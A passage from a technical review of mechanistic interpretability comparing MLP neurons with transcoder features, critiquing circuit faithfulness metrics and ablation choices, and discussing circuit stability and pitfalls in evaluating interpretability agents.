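where *m* is the layer's output, *m̂* its reconstruction and *m̄* its average. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 1. They measure the match with the model's predictions by KL divergence. Suppose the output has two coordinates with variances of 1 and 9, and the predictions depend only on the first. A substitute that gets the first coordinate right and always outputs the average for the second has an FVU of 0.9 and no KL divergence. One that does the reverse has an FVU of only 0.1 but loses everything the predictions depend on. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's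 behaviour.

The neurons' win on KL divergence depends on a correction, however. Without it, pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, worse than guessing the average. The correction is a matrix *W* and a bias *b* that act on the pruned output:

$$W \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i v_i + b = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\,(W v_i) + b$$

The correction matrix leaves each neuron's activation *a<sub>i</sub>* unchanged and gives the neuron a new fixed output vector. The result is as readable as before, but the output vectors are no longer the model's own. More importantly, the correction was trained directly for low KL divergence as well as good reconstruction, and the transcoders got no such correction. A fair test would train the same matrix on top of each transcoder and repeat the comparison. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the neurons' advantage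 comes from the neurons themselves rather than the correction.

The reconstruction result is also uncertain. Adding a linear skip connection from the layer's input reduced the neurons' disadvantage relative to transcoders according to the main text, but put the neurons ahead according to the appendix. Transcoders can have skip connections too, so a fair comparison would again give both methods the same additions.

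Comparing Jacobians favours neurons by design. In late layers of the Gemma models, the pruned layer's Jacobian had a cosine similarity with the full layer's that was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's. But the pruned layer's Jacobian is part of the full layer's, built from the same weights, whereas a transcoder has to learn its Jacobian without being trained on the original.

### General concepts and specific word pairs

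Probing tests whether a unit's activation reveals a property of the text. For each of 113 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is toxic, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit that best separated the two classes in training examples. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one. Neurons had a higher average AUC than learned features in all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.07.

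According to the appendix, these were unpruned neurons, so their weak activations also counted. That may explain much of their lead. In Gemma 2 2B, Ye and colleagues measured a probing accuracy of 0.827 with all neurons, 0.768 with only the ten strongest per token, and 0.854 with a transcoder. A randomly initialised model reached 0.798. If a property can be detected with random weights, a good score is weak evidence that a unit represents it. Ye and colleagues' redundancy test, where lower is better, has the same weakness. The random model scored 0.007, compared with 0.000 for neurons and 0.025 for the transcoder.

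The transcoders did best on specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and tested which units could distinguish text containing the whole pair from text containing only one of the words. Transcoder features did better, but neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most activated each selected unit contained the pair for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. The neurons' activations could therefore be used to detect the pairs, even though no neuron responded mainly to one pair.

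This is the clearest advantage for learned features in the study, though it depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, one type of transcoder scored 21.7 per cent and another 2.6 per cent, although both detected the pairs equally well.

How neurons and features compare on clarity depends on which activations are examined. A language model saw ten excerpts for each of two units and had to match a further excerpt to the right unit. It did about equally well on neurons and features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when they came from the full range. A researcher who labels a neuron from its top examples is therefore likely to get a sensible label that doesn't cover its weaker activity. That weaker activity may matter in GPT-2's greater-than mechanism, because the answer comes from adding up hundreds of neurons.

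### How many features are neurons in disguise?

Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder features have no similar neuron in the original layer, while Shabalin and Piotrowski found that over half of all feature activations in late layers come from features that closely match a neuron. The results are compatible because the second weights each feature by how often it is active. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9 per cent of features match a neuron, but they account for 63.8 per cent of activations.

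At the same relative depth, the share of matching activations ranges from 38 per cent in a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B to 82.8 per cent in one for Gemma 3 27B. With a stricter matching threshold, the average share over the second half of each model ranges from 14 to 59 per cent across the 13 transcoders. Early layers tend to have fewer matches. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as a preliminary sign that such cross-layer connections may not reflect the model's own computation.

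A matching feature is typically active about a third as often as the neuron it matches. It behaves like the neuron with a higher threshold, so it keeps only the strong activations, which are the easiest to interpret.

In a case study on addition in Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether features that don't closely match neurons matter. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and zeroing them cut accuracy from about 94 to 23.6 per cent. In a transcoder for that layer, 87 features write to the same part of the output, and 63 of them closely match neurons. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6 per cent. Removing only the 63 cut it to 75.2 per cent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

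The results suggest that those 24 features affect accuracy and are not, as the researchers believe, products of incomplete training. Removing the other 63 features leaves accuracy at 75.2 per cent and removing all 87 leaves it at 30.6, so removing the 24 as well lowers it by about 45 points. They may be backups whose effect stays hidden while the main features are active, like the redundant features that Chen and colleagues found in cross-layer transcoders.

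### Grouping units in attribution graphs

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) compared neurons and features by how easily a language model could sort them into meaningful groups. They built attribution graphs for 100 questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B, once with transcoder features and once with neurons. GPT-5 mini described each unit from the text that activated it and the tokens it promoted, then either grouped it with related units or left it out.

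Patel and colleagues took more care than most to treat neurons and features alike. They collected text examples for both from the same corpus, with the same number of tokens and context length, and described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. GPT-5 mini placed 60.2 per cent of the features in groups, but only 21.6 per cent of the neurons. The researchers take this as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clear concept.

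The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the graphs contained about 148 neurons and only 45 features on average. Patel and colleagues deliberately kept more neurons so that similar numbers of neurons and features would end up in groups. In absolute terms, neurons were slightly ahead, with 32 grouped per graph compared with 27 features. The extra neurons had less influence on the answer and were presumably less likely to fit a group. A comparison at equal *k* would use the top 45 of each.

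The graphs differed more tellingly in which concepts they contained. For the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont, the step between the city and the answer, but the neuron graph had none. Arora and colleagues found a Texas group among Llama's neurons, so neurons can represent such a step, but perhaps less reliably or only in some models.

A group of features can be coherent without explaining the mechanism. On about 200 addition problems, Patel and colleagues' method produced 1,885 groups of transcoder features, but only 12 had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most were about particular digits or the plus sign. Yet in a test on 20 of these graphs, a language model could pick out a group's member from ten descriptions 87 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The test measures whether a group is coherent,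 which is much easier to achieve than explaining the calculation.

### The best case for each side

The best argument for neurons is that they are already part of the model. They need no further training, so they don't vary between training runs as learned features can, and they leave no reconstruction error. They also share an advantage that researchers usually credit to transcoders. Apart from the rescaling in between, a neuron *i* adds its activation times *k<sub>j</sub>* · *v<sub>i</sub>* to the input of a later neuron *j*, and that dot product is the same for every input, just as it is between two transcoder features. Transcoders add sparsity, so far fewer units are active at once and there are fewer contributions to follow.

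The best argument for learned features is that they can separate concepts that share neurons. The word pairs and the missing Vermont group are hard to explain as side effects of the measure, and the greater-than features in MLP 10 have a simple description that the most important neurons lack. These are substantial benefits for someone who wants a short first account of a layer, even if it is approximate.

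Since many features behave like neurons with a higher threshold, a new greater-than test should compare the ordinary neurons of MLP 10, the same neurons with only the strongest activations kept on each token, and the transcoder features. The test would rank the units in each group by direct effect, resample their activations from the 01 prompt, and evaluate all three groups on the same separate set of prompts. If the neurons with only their strongest activations performed as well as the features, the transcoder's advantage below 24 units would come mostly from removing weak activations. If the features still performed better, and a second transcoder found similar ones, that would be good evidence that they capture directions in the layer's computation that no single neuron provides.

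## When the faithfulness score picks the worse circuit

Faithfulness is measured on a model that is almost entirely ablated. A greater-than circuit of 235 connections, for example, leaves out more than 99 per cent of the connections in GPT-2 small. The remaining components run under conditions that never occur in normal use, and the score depends partly on how they behave in them.

### The ablation sets the task

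Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define a test of this kind:

- the units of the graph, such as heads and MLP layers, neurons or features
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions to ablate
- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or repair a run on the altered one
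- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

In a comparison of seven circuit studies, including Hanna and colleagues' work on greater-than, no two had made the same six choices. Rescoring published circuits showed that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation often changed the faithfulness score significantly.

We can test whether the greater-than circuit is enough to produce the answer in two ways. We can run the 1732 prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with values from the 01 prompt, or we can run the 01 prompt and insert the outputs that the circuit's components had on the 1732 prompt. In the second test, an inserted output from MLP 8 reaches every later head and MLP layer, including heads outside the circuit, so its score can include effects from routes the circuit doesn't contain.

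Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Resampling from the 01 prompt keeps whatever the two prompts share, so the circuit only has to make the answer depend on the start year. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to supply everything else the model needs to produce any year.

### How ablation changes a circuit's inputs

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context distortion" for the change in the inputs to the components being tested. A small invented model shows how this distortion can reverse a ranking.

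Two neurons, A and B, both push towards the right answer. Both receive a signal *s*, which is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Neuron A also receives a constant 0.8 from components that neither circuit includes. Their activations are

$$A = \text{ReLU}(s + 0.8 - 1.2) \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(0.5s - 0.2)$$

On the original prompt, A is 0.6 and B is 0.3, so the full model's total is 0.9. We compare a circuit that keeps only A with one that keeps only B.

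| Ablation | Circuit with A | Circuit with B |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.3 |

Resampling leaves the constant outside signal at 0.8, and the circuit with A comes closer to the full model than the circuit with B. Zero ablation removes the signal, which turns A off, so the circuit with B comes closer. Resampling is safe here only because the signal is the same on every prompt. If it varied, an ordinary value from another prompt could also turn A off.

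This problem affects tests inside a single layer less. The neurons of MLP 10 don't feed each other, so ablating some of them leaves the inputs of the others unchanged. In the top-*k* comparison of neurons and transcoder features, only MLP 11 and the final rescaling receive unusual inputs. The problem applies in full to circuits of neurons or features spread over several layers.

### Two rankings of the same circuits

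Geng and colleagues measured how often choosing between two circuits of equal size by faithfulness gives the worse one. They started with published circuits for four tasks (greater-than, indirect object identification, docstring completion and predicting acronyms) and ten small models with known circuits. Their reference circuit for greater-than has 235 connections. They made alternatives by replacing 1, 12, 24, 47, 118 or 176 of these with connections from elsewhere in GPT-2 small. They made 30 versions for each number of replacements, which gave 180 circuits and 16,110 pairs. They didn't use a search method to produce these circuits, so any wrong ranking must come from the evaluation.

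They then ranked every pair in two ways. For faithfulness (*F*), they used the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, and repeated this under resampling, mean and zero ablation. For held-out behaviour (*Q*), they ran the circuit on 100 other prompts, always under resampling, with three different replacement prompts for each. On most tasks *Q* is the share of answers that match the full model's. On greater-than it is the share of answers that are later than the start year. A pair counts as misranked if, for a better circuit *B* and a worse circuit *W*,

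$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The table shows how often this happened on the greater-than task for KL divergence and two other scores that Geng and colleagues computed from the same runs. Their logit difference averages over the valid and invalid years, as Xu's does.

| Score | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
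| Probability difference | 2.7% | 4.7% | 29.7% |
| Logit difference | 9.2% | 11.1% | 24.6% |

A score unrelated to held-out behaviour would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if there were ties, so zero ablation with KL divergence was no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate, compared with 1.2 points under resampling and 1.1 under mean ablation.

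Zero ablation can be more reliable than mean ablation, depending on the faithfulness score. On indirect object identification, KL divergence misranked the reference circuit against an edited one in 33.9 per cent of cases under mean ablation but only 3.9 per cent under zero ablation. Logit difference misranked them in 5.0 per cent of cases under mean ablation and 78.9 per cent under zero ablation. A researcher therefore has to check the ablation and the score together.

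### Is held-out behaviour a fair yardstick?

Geng and colleagues also measured held-out behaviour under resampling. A circuit that needs the usual constants from the rest of the model therefore does well on both held-out behaviour and faithfulness under resampling, but badly under zero ablation. If they had measured behaviour under zero ablation instead, zero ablation would probably have looked better and resampling worse. The gap between 4.4 and 53.4 per cent is thus weak evidence that resampling better identifies the model's real mechanism.

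*Q* is also a coarse measure on the greater-than task. A circuit that always answered 99 would get a nearly perfect *Q*, while the KL divergence would correctly penalise it. With 100 prompts and three replacements each, a single changed answer moves *Q* by 0.33 points. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked the reference against three of the 180 edited circuits, and each of the three differed from the reference by one answer out of 300. The average misranked pair of edited circuits differed by three or four answers. Much of the 4.4 per cent could be noise, or real differences in the probabilities that *Q* can't detect.

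If the score misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs under zero ablation and 4.4 per cent under resampling, then it ranks at least 49 per cent of pairs differently under the two ablations. The objection doesn't affect this finding, which holds however anyone measures behaviour. A researcher who switched from resampling to zero ablation would change which circuit scores as more faithful in about half of all pairs, without changing the circuits or the score's formula.

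The study also found serious errors when both measurements used resampling, but they were rare in this set of circuits. Across the four language-model tasks, KL divergence misranked 2,879 of about 50,500 pairs of edited circuits, and the circuits in 333 of those pairs differed by at least 5 points.

### Circuits from search methods

Edited circuits help isolate the problem, but in practice people choose between circuits found by search methods. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (a method similar to edge pruning) 30 times each per task and cut every result to the size of the reference circuit. When both circuits in a pair came from the same method, KL divergence under resampling misranked between 13.2 per cent (Edge-SP) and 24.4 per cent (EAP-IG) of pairs on the four language-model tasks.

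These rates are higher than for edited circuits, probably because the circuits are harder to tell apart. On greater-than, EAP-IG's circuits had an average accuracy of 99.7 per cent, the same as the reference, and the score misranked 23 per cent of the pairs. EAP's circuits averaged 95.8 per cent, and the score misranked 5.3 per cent of the pairs. Across all four tasks and methods, the median loss in a misranked pair was 0.67 points, and the loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs.

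When choosing among the outputs of a good method under resampling, someone who only wants a circuit that performs the task can therefore mostly ignore the problem. It matters more to someone who wants to explain the model, because two circuits with nearly the same accuracy can contain different connections.

### Restoring the missing signals

To test whether altered inputs really cause the wrong rankings, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In each pair, the circuits differed by at least 0.5 points in held-out behaviour, and faithfulness put the worse one ahead on both sets of prompts. The researchers then undid part of the ablation:

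1. They picked some of the model's components at random.
2. For connections into these components that the circuit left out, they put back the values from the intact model's run on the same prompt.
3. They did this for both circuits and recomputed the faithfulness scores.
4. If the better circuit now came out ahead, they tried the same selection on the other set of prompts.

The experiment allowed up to 50 random selections of components to restore per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts, including 49 of the 50 pairs originally misranked under resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible components was enough. This was typically a single component with 17 connections.

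The result supports the idea that a circuit's score can depend heavily on a few inputs from outside it. However, the 96 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 50 attempts give each pair many chances to flip. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs, and counting how many of those flip, would provide a control. The restored values also come from the original prompt, so on greater-than they may give the circuit information about the start year that it should have obtained itself. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can do this, and offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a replacement for faithfulness.

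### Models with a known mechanism

Nobody fully knows how GPT-2 small does the greater-than task, so even the reference circuit could be wrong. One way to avoid this problem is to build a model that implements a mechanism chosen in advance. Tracr does this by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language for describing computations that transformers can perform, and the compiled model is guaranteed to carry it out.

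Compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, that no two features share a direction, and that the task uses only a small part of the available space. These differences can make a method look better than it is. ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zero ablation on tiny transformers, but these were compiled with Tracr. Zeroing a component is a mild change in a model full of zeros, so that success is no reason to use zero ablation on GPT-2 small.

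InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that combine a known circuit with more ordinary weights. Most of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and one is a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP layer in a new model, then trained the model on three things at once. It had to give the right answers. When they swapped in a step's value from another input, in the program and in the model, the two outputs had to match. And when they swapped the value of a component without an assigned step, the answer had to stay the same:

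$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s))\big)$$

Here *b* and *s* are two inputs, *y<sub>b</sub>* is the right answer to *b*, and *V* is a component outside the circuit, which receives its value from *s*. Without this last requirement, components outside the circuit sometimes did part of the computation even though the assigned components behaved as intended. The 16 main models passed every swap test on the validation data.

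The evidence that InterpBench models resemble normally trained ones is encouraging but limited. In an example task, the weights of an MLP output matrix in the InterpBench model were distributed much more like a normally trained model's than the Tracr model's were. Gupta and colleagues also ablated the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. On 11 tasks, the InterpBench model's accuracy after ablation tracked a normally trained model's more closely than the Tracr model's did.

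The models are still tiny. The one for indirect object identification has six layers with four heads each and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each model does a single task, so it has few enough features that it doesn't need to pack them into shared directions. That packing is one of the main difficulties with MLP layers in GPT-2. InterpBench also treats each MLP layer as one unit, so it can show whether a method finds the right layer, but it has no ground truth for what the neurons inside that layer do.

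In Geng and colleagues' results on ten of these models, KL divergence under resampling misranked 50 of 1,769 comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one, always by less than 5 points. Under zero ablation it misranked 539, 364 of them by at least 5 points. The known circuits all score above 97 per cent on held-out behaviour, so an edited circuit can't be better by 5 points. In those 364 cases, KL divergence therefore ranked a worse, edited circuit above the known one.

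InterpBench favors resampling over zero ablation, though. Its models are trained by swapping values between inputs, which is resampling, and components outside the circuit are allowed to contribute constants, which zeroing removes. The 364 cases therefore show that a correct circuit can fail a zero-ablation test because it depends on those constants, but zero ablation might not do as badly in other models.

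### How much circuits vary with data and settings

The result of a circuit search depends on the sample of prompts as well as on the model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard therefore treat a circuit as an estimate with a margin of error in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). They measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used EAP's estimates of the effects instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A search applies a cutoff to these averages, so a small change in a connection's average can decide whether the circuit includes it.

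For the greater-than task, Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits by varying the data, the replacement values, the pruning rule, and how they estimated and averaged effects. Together the circuits used 464 of the 32,491 connections. Only 94 connections occurred in at least 30 per cent of the circuits, and only a few occurred in more than 80 per cent (seven according to the paper's text, four according to its list).

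The most frequent connections support the central part of the manual circuit. MLP 10's connection to the logits occurred in 92 per cent of the circuits, and the one from MLP 9 to MLP 10 in 89 per cent. The results for attention heads match the manual circuit less closely. Head 9.9's connection to the logits occurred in 84 per cent of the circuits, although Hanna and colleagues' circuit doesn't contain that head. Head 9.1, which had the largest direct effect of any head in their study, was connected to the logits in only 52 per cent. MLP 10's importance is therefore robust to these choices, but which heads serve it is much less certain.

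Méloux and colleagues also repeated the search on bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the same size drawn from the original prompts with replacement. They measured the overlap between circuits by the Jaccard index (shared connections divided by the total in either circuit). On greater-than in Llama 3.2 1B, the average index was 0.42 for bootstrap samples, 0.64 for paraphrased prompts and 0.74 for fresh prompts from the same generator.

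Both high and low Jaccard indices need a closer look. GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement had a perfect index of 1.00, but with the default settings the circuit has only one connection. Llama 3.2 1B's agreement circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 80 per cent of prompts, so it matters less whether they resemble each other.

### When tie-breaking creates the overlap

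Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that a line of code accounted for most of an apparent similarity between two models' circuits. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. From each model's extracted circuits, they took the ten attention heads, out of 1,024, with the most connections. The average Jaccard index between the two models was 0.666, which suggests that they share much of their circuits.

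But many heads had the same count, and the code broke ties by the heads' order in the model. Both models had the same long tie, so the code picked the same head numbers in each. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. Two random sets of ten heads would have an index of about 0.005, so very little of the agreement was left.

The result also depended on what they compared. For groups of similar connections, the index was 0.163, hardly above the 0.155 from drawing groups at random in proportion to their scores. Two searches on the same model gave a high index, 0.78 to 0.80, but random selection gave 0.75 to 0.77. A low overlap is hard to interpret too, because the same head number need not do the same job in two separately trained models. The models could use the same procedure with different heads.

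Even a known circuit can have different sizes depending on how it is evaluated. For one InterpBench model, the diagram of the circuit has 30 connections, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to reproduce its behaviour in their tests, because InterpBench's evaluation retains everything that a component sends out. Overlap figures based on the 30 connections could differ widely from those based on the 587, even though both would describe the same mechanism.

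### Why several circuits can fit one behaviour

More prompts and better estimates would remove some of this variation. Méloux and colleagues distinguish that part from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data wouldn't single out one circuit. Their experiments can't separate the two, but non-identifiability could plausibly arise.

Suppose three routes each add 0.4 to the right answer's logit, and without them the wrong answer leads by 0.7. The full model gets the answer right by 3 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.5. Any two routes are also enough, with a margin of 0.1, but one is not. This gives three equally good two-route circuits, and any two of them have a Jaccard index of only 1/3. Completeness doesn't distinguish them, since removing any of these circuits leaves one route and a wrong answer. The logit difference would show that each circuit misses part of the mechanism, but it would be the same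 for all three. The circuit a search returns would depend on tiny differences in the estimated scores.

Real circuits show a similar pattern. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. Six of the circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts, so they were about equally good by this measure. But their overlap with a typical circuit from the set, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.09 to 1. Sheng and Fu also cite a search method that penalises overlap with circuits it has already found. That method produced several structurally distinct, faithful circuits for a single task.

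A faithful circuit is therefore one sufficient set of connections, possibly among many. A researcher can't conclude that the full model doesn't use a connection just because the circuit omits it. If a search omits the connection from head 9.1 to the logits, that connection may still contribute to the full model's output, while other connections compensate for its absence in the circuit.

### Checks to run and report

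On GPT-2 small most of the following checks are affordable, especially with a fast search method such as EAP-IG.

1. Report all six of Miller and colleagues' choices, along with the score, the cutoff and the rule for ties. If the rule depends on the order of components, replace it with random selection and repeat it several times.
2. Score the circuit under both resampling and mean ablation, with KL divergence and the probability difference. If the preferred circuit changes, report both results. Zero ablation can be a third test, but it shouldn't decide the choice alone.
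3. Compare circuits of the same size on prompts that played no part in the search. Resample those prompts to get a confidence interval for the difference, and treat the circuits as tied if the interval includes zero.
4. Run the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Sheng and Fu's results show why this number needs a random baseline of the same size beside it.
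5. Try the method with the same settings on several InterpBench models. Failure there is a warning, while success mainly shows that it can find the right heads and layers in small models.
6. List how often each connection occurs across the repeated searches, and base the explanation on those that recur. For greater-than, this would support the claim that MLP 10 writes directly to the logits, but not an exact list of the heads that bring it the start year.

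## Testing whether the explanation can be used

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly even when nobody knows what its parts do. Someone who understands a part should be able to predict what activates it and how the model's answers change when it is switched off. They may also notice something that earlier researchers missed.

### Rating features without knowing their source

A modest first test is whether a person can see any pattern in the text that activates a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder for one MLP layer of Pythia 410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's inputs. They shuffled the features and rated each one using the text excerpts that activated it most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

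| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The two networks were well matched, with an average of 44 and 48 active features per token and almost the same effect on the model's prediction loss. But the difference between 82 and 76 per cent is only three features, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to +22 percentage points. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the two are about equally interpretable. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but either method could still be clearly better.

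Of the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder responded to one particular token, such as "oc" in the middle of a word, whatever the context. The other 35 transcoder features and 22 SAE features followed a pattern that depends on context. This larger gap is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from one layer, with one SAE and one transcoder.

The rating is also based only on the strongest activations, and it doesn't measure what a feature does to the output or whether the rater's description is right. In a stricter test, a second person would try to use the description to pick out the tokens that activate the feature in new text. The comparison didn't include neurons.

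### Describing a feature before seeing its examples

In a harder test, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine random features from the layer 8 transcoder of GPT-2 small and tried to work out from the circuit alone what activates them. Only after settling on a description did they look at the text. They followed three rules:

- They could refer to prompts by number but not look at any of the tokens.
- They could run these prompts and use the resulting activations and the paths between features.
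- They could use anything that depends only on the weights, such as the token scores in a feature's de-embedding.

The rules guard against confirmation bias. A researcher who has already seen the examples may follow only the paths that fit them and miss other things the feature responds to. The researcher may also ignore paths that make no sense, which hides faults in the method.

For feature 355, the study went as follows:

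1. The researchers chose prompt 5701, where the feature has an activation of 11.91 at token 37, and traced the strongest paths leading to it.
2. At token 37 itself, the paths led back to two layer 0 features. The top tokens in both de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon.
3. At token 36, they found a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967, and at token 31 one for opening brackets.
4. At token 35, they found a layer 6 feature whose largest fixed weights came from layer 0 features for surnames.

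They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations. Their analysis of a second prompt again pointed to an opening bracket, a year and a semicolon, along with a feature for words such as "Accessed" and "Springer". When they finally read the text, they found that the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" and that the other top examples broadly fit the guess.

The researchers expected part of a surname at token 35, but it was probably the comma after "Poeck", since other paths had pointed to "P" at token 32 and "ck" at token 34. They noticed that their analysis had never turned up a comma, so they compared the feature's activation on "(Leisman, 1976;" and "(Leisman 1976;". It was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without, so the comma hardly matters. When they replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the description still held, but the activation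 dropped to about 4.9 on both strings, only about 40 per cent of its original value.

Dunefsky and colleagues count five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. According to their full list, seven of the nine followed a stricter rule that banned using information about which layer 0 features were active on a prompt. Those features tend to stand for single tokens, so knowing which ones are active can reveal much of the text.

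The count needs some care to interpret because the researchers graded their own guesses and the features varied in difficulty. One success was identifying a feature for the word "All". Another was predicting that a feature would be largely uninterpretable and sometimes respond to Cyrillic text.

The mistakes are more informative. For feature 479, the circuits on three prompts repeatedly led to "estimated", and the researchers guessed that the feature responds to phrases like "with a total estimated". Many of the strongest examples fitted this guess, but weaker ones looked quite different. All three prompts came from the six strongest in the sample, so the study was unlikely to reveal this difference.

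For feature 235, the weights suggested past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but every top example contained a form of "caught". In further tests, the activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball", so even "a form of 'caught'" was too broad a description. With transcoders in place of the earlier MLP layers, the two values were 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had weakened the distinction that best describes the feature.

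Predicting a feature's behaviour from its circuit is therefore possible but unreliable. Dunefsky and colleagues didn't try this with neurons, so the result doesn't show that transcoders are better for this purpose.

### Why recovering a known circuit is weak evidence

The greater-than task can't serve as a blind test because Hanna and colleagues published their account of it in 2023. Anyone who has read that account knows which layers to examine and which plots to make, and can stop searching once the results look familiar. The account is also incomplete, so a method that reveals something new could look worse than one that only reproduces it.

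*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) investigated these problems with an AI agent that explains circuits. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it designs experiments, such as patching or direct logit attribution, and revises its hypotheses. A further step groups components with the same role. A second model, GPT-5, then matches each explanation to one of the roles in the published study.

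The researchers ran the agent on six published circuits, including greater-than. They also tested a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. Both came fairly close to the published accounts but didn't consistently match them. The agent did only about as well as the simpler system, though it made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component.

A good score on greater-than means especially little because the answer key has only two roles. Eight attention heads (head 6.1 and the seven listed earlier) identify the start year, and four MLP layers compute greater-than. A system could get every role right just by checking whether each component is a head or an MLP layer. The key also lists all four MLP layers as directly making later years more likely, although Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 8 works mainly through the layers after it. A system that discovered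 this difference would get no extra credit.

In another case, the agent may have been right and the published answer wrong. The published circuit for the Mary-and-John task in Pythia 160M includes a head that supposedly attends to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. Results like this make an explanation method useful, but comparing the agent's answer with the published one would count this result as an error.

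### Recall, guessing and two better tests

An AI agent's training data may also have included the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of familiarity with the circuit. During the test, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and made mistakes. Original wording and imperfect answers therefore don't prove that an agent worked out the answer itself.

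The evidence for direct recall covers only this circuit. For another task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm similar to the published one. Few well-studied circuits exist, and their roles are often easy to guess from the prompts. This is true of greater-than even if Claude has never seen the paper.

To check whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers gradually replaced the results with shuffled versions:

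$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

On the Mary-and-John task, performance fell substantially once the noise level α exceeded 0.7. An agent relying only on memory would still have known the prompts and the component's position in the model, so its performance should not have fallen. The results therefore did influence the agent's answers. At lower noise levels, performance hardly changed, perhaps because the agent relied partly on memory or could still see the pattern through the noise.

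Their second test doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what they copy (OV). They measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical predictions:

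$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

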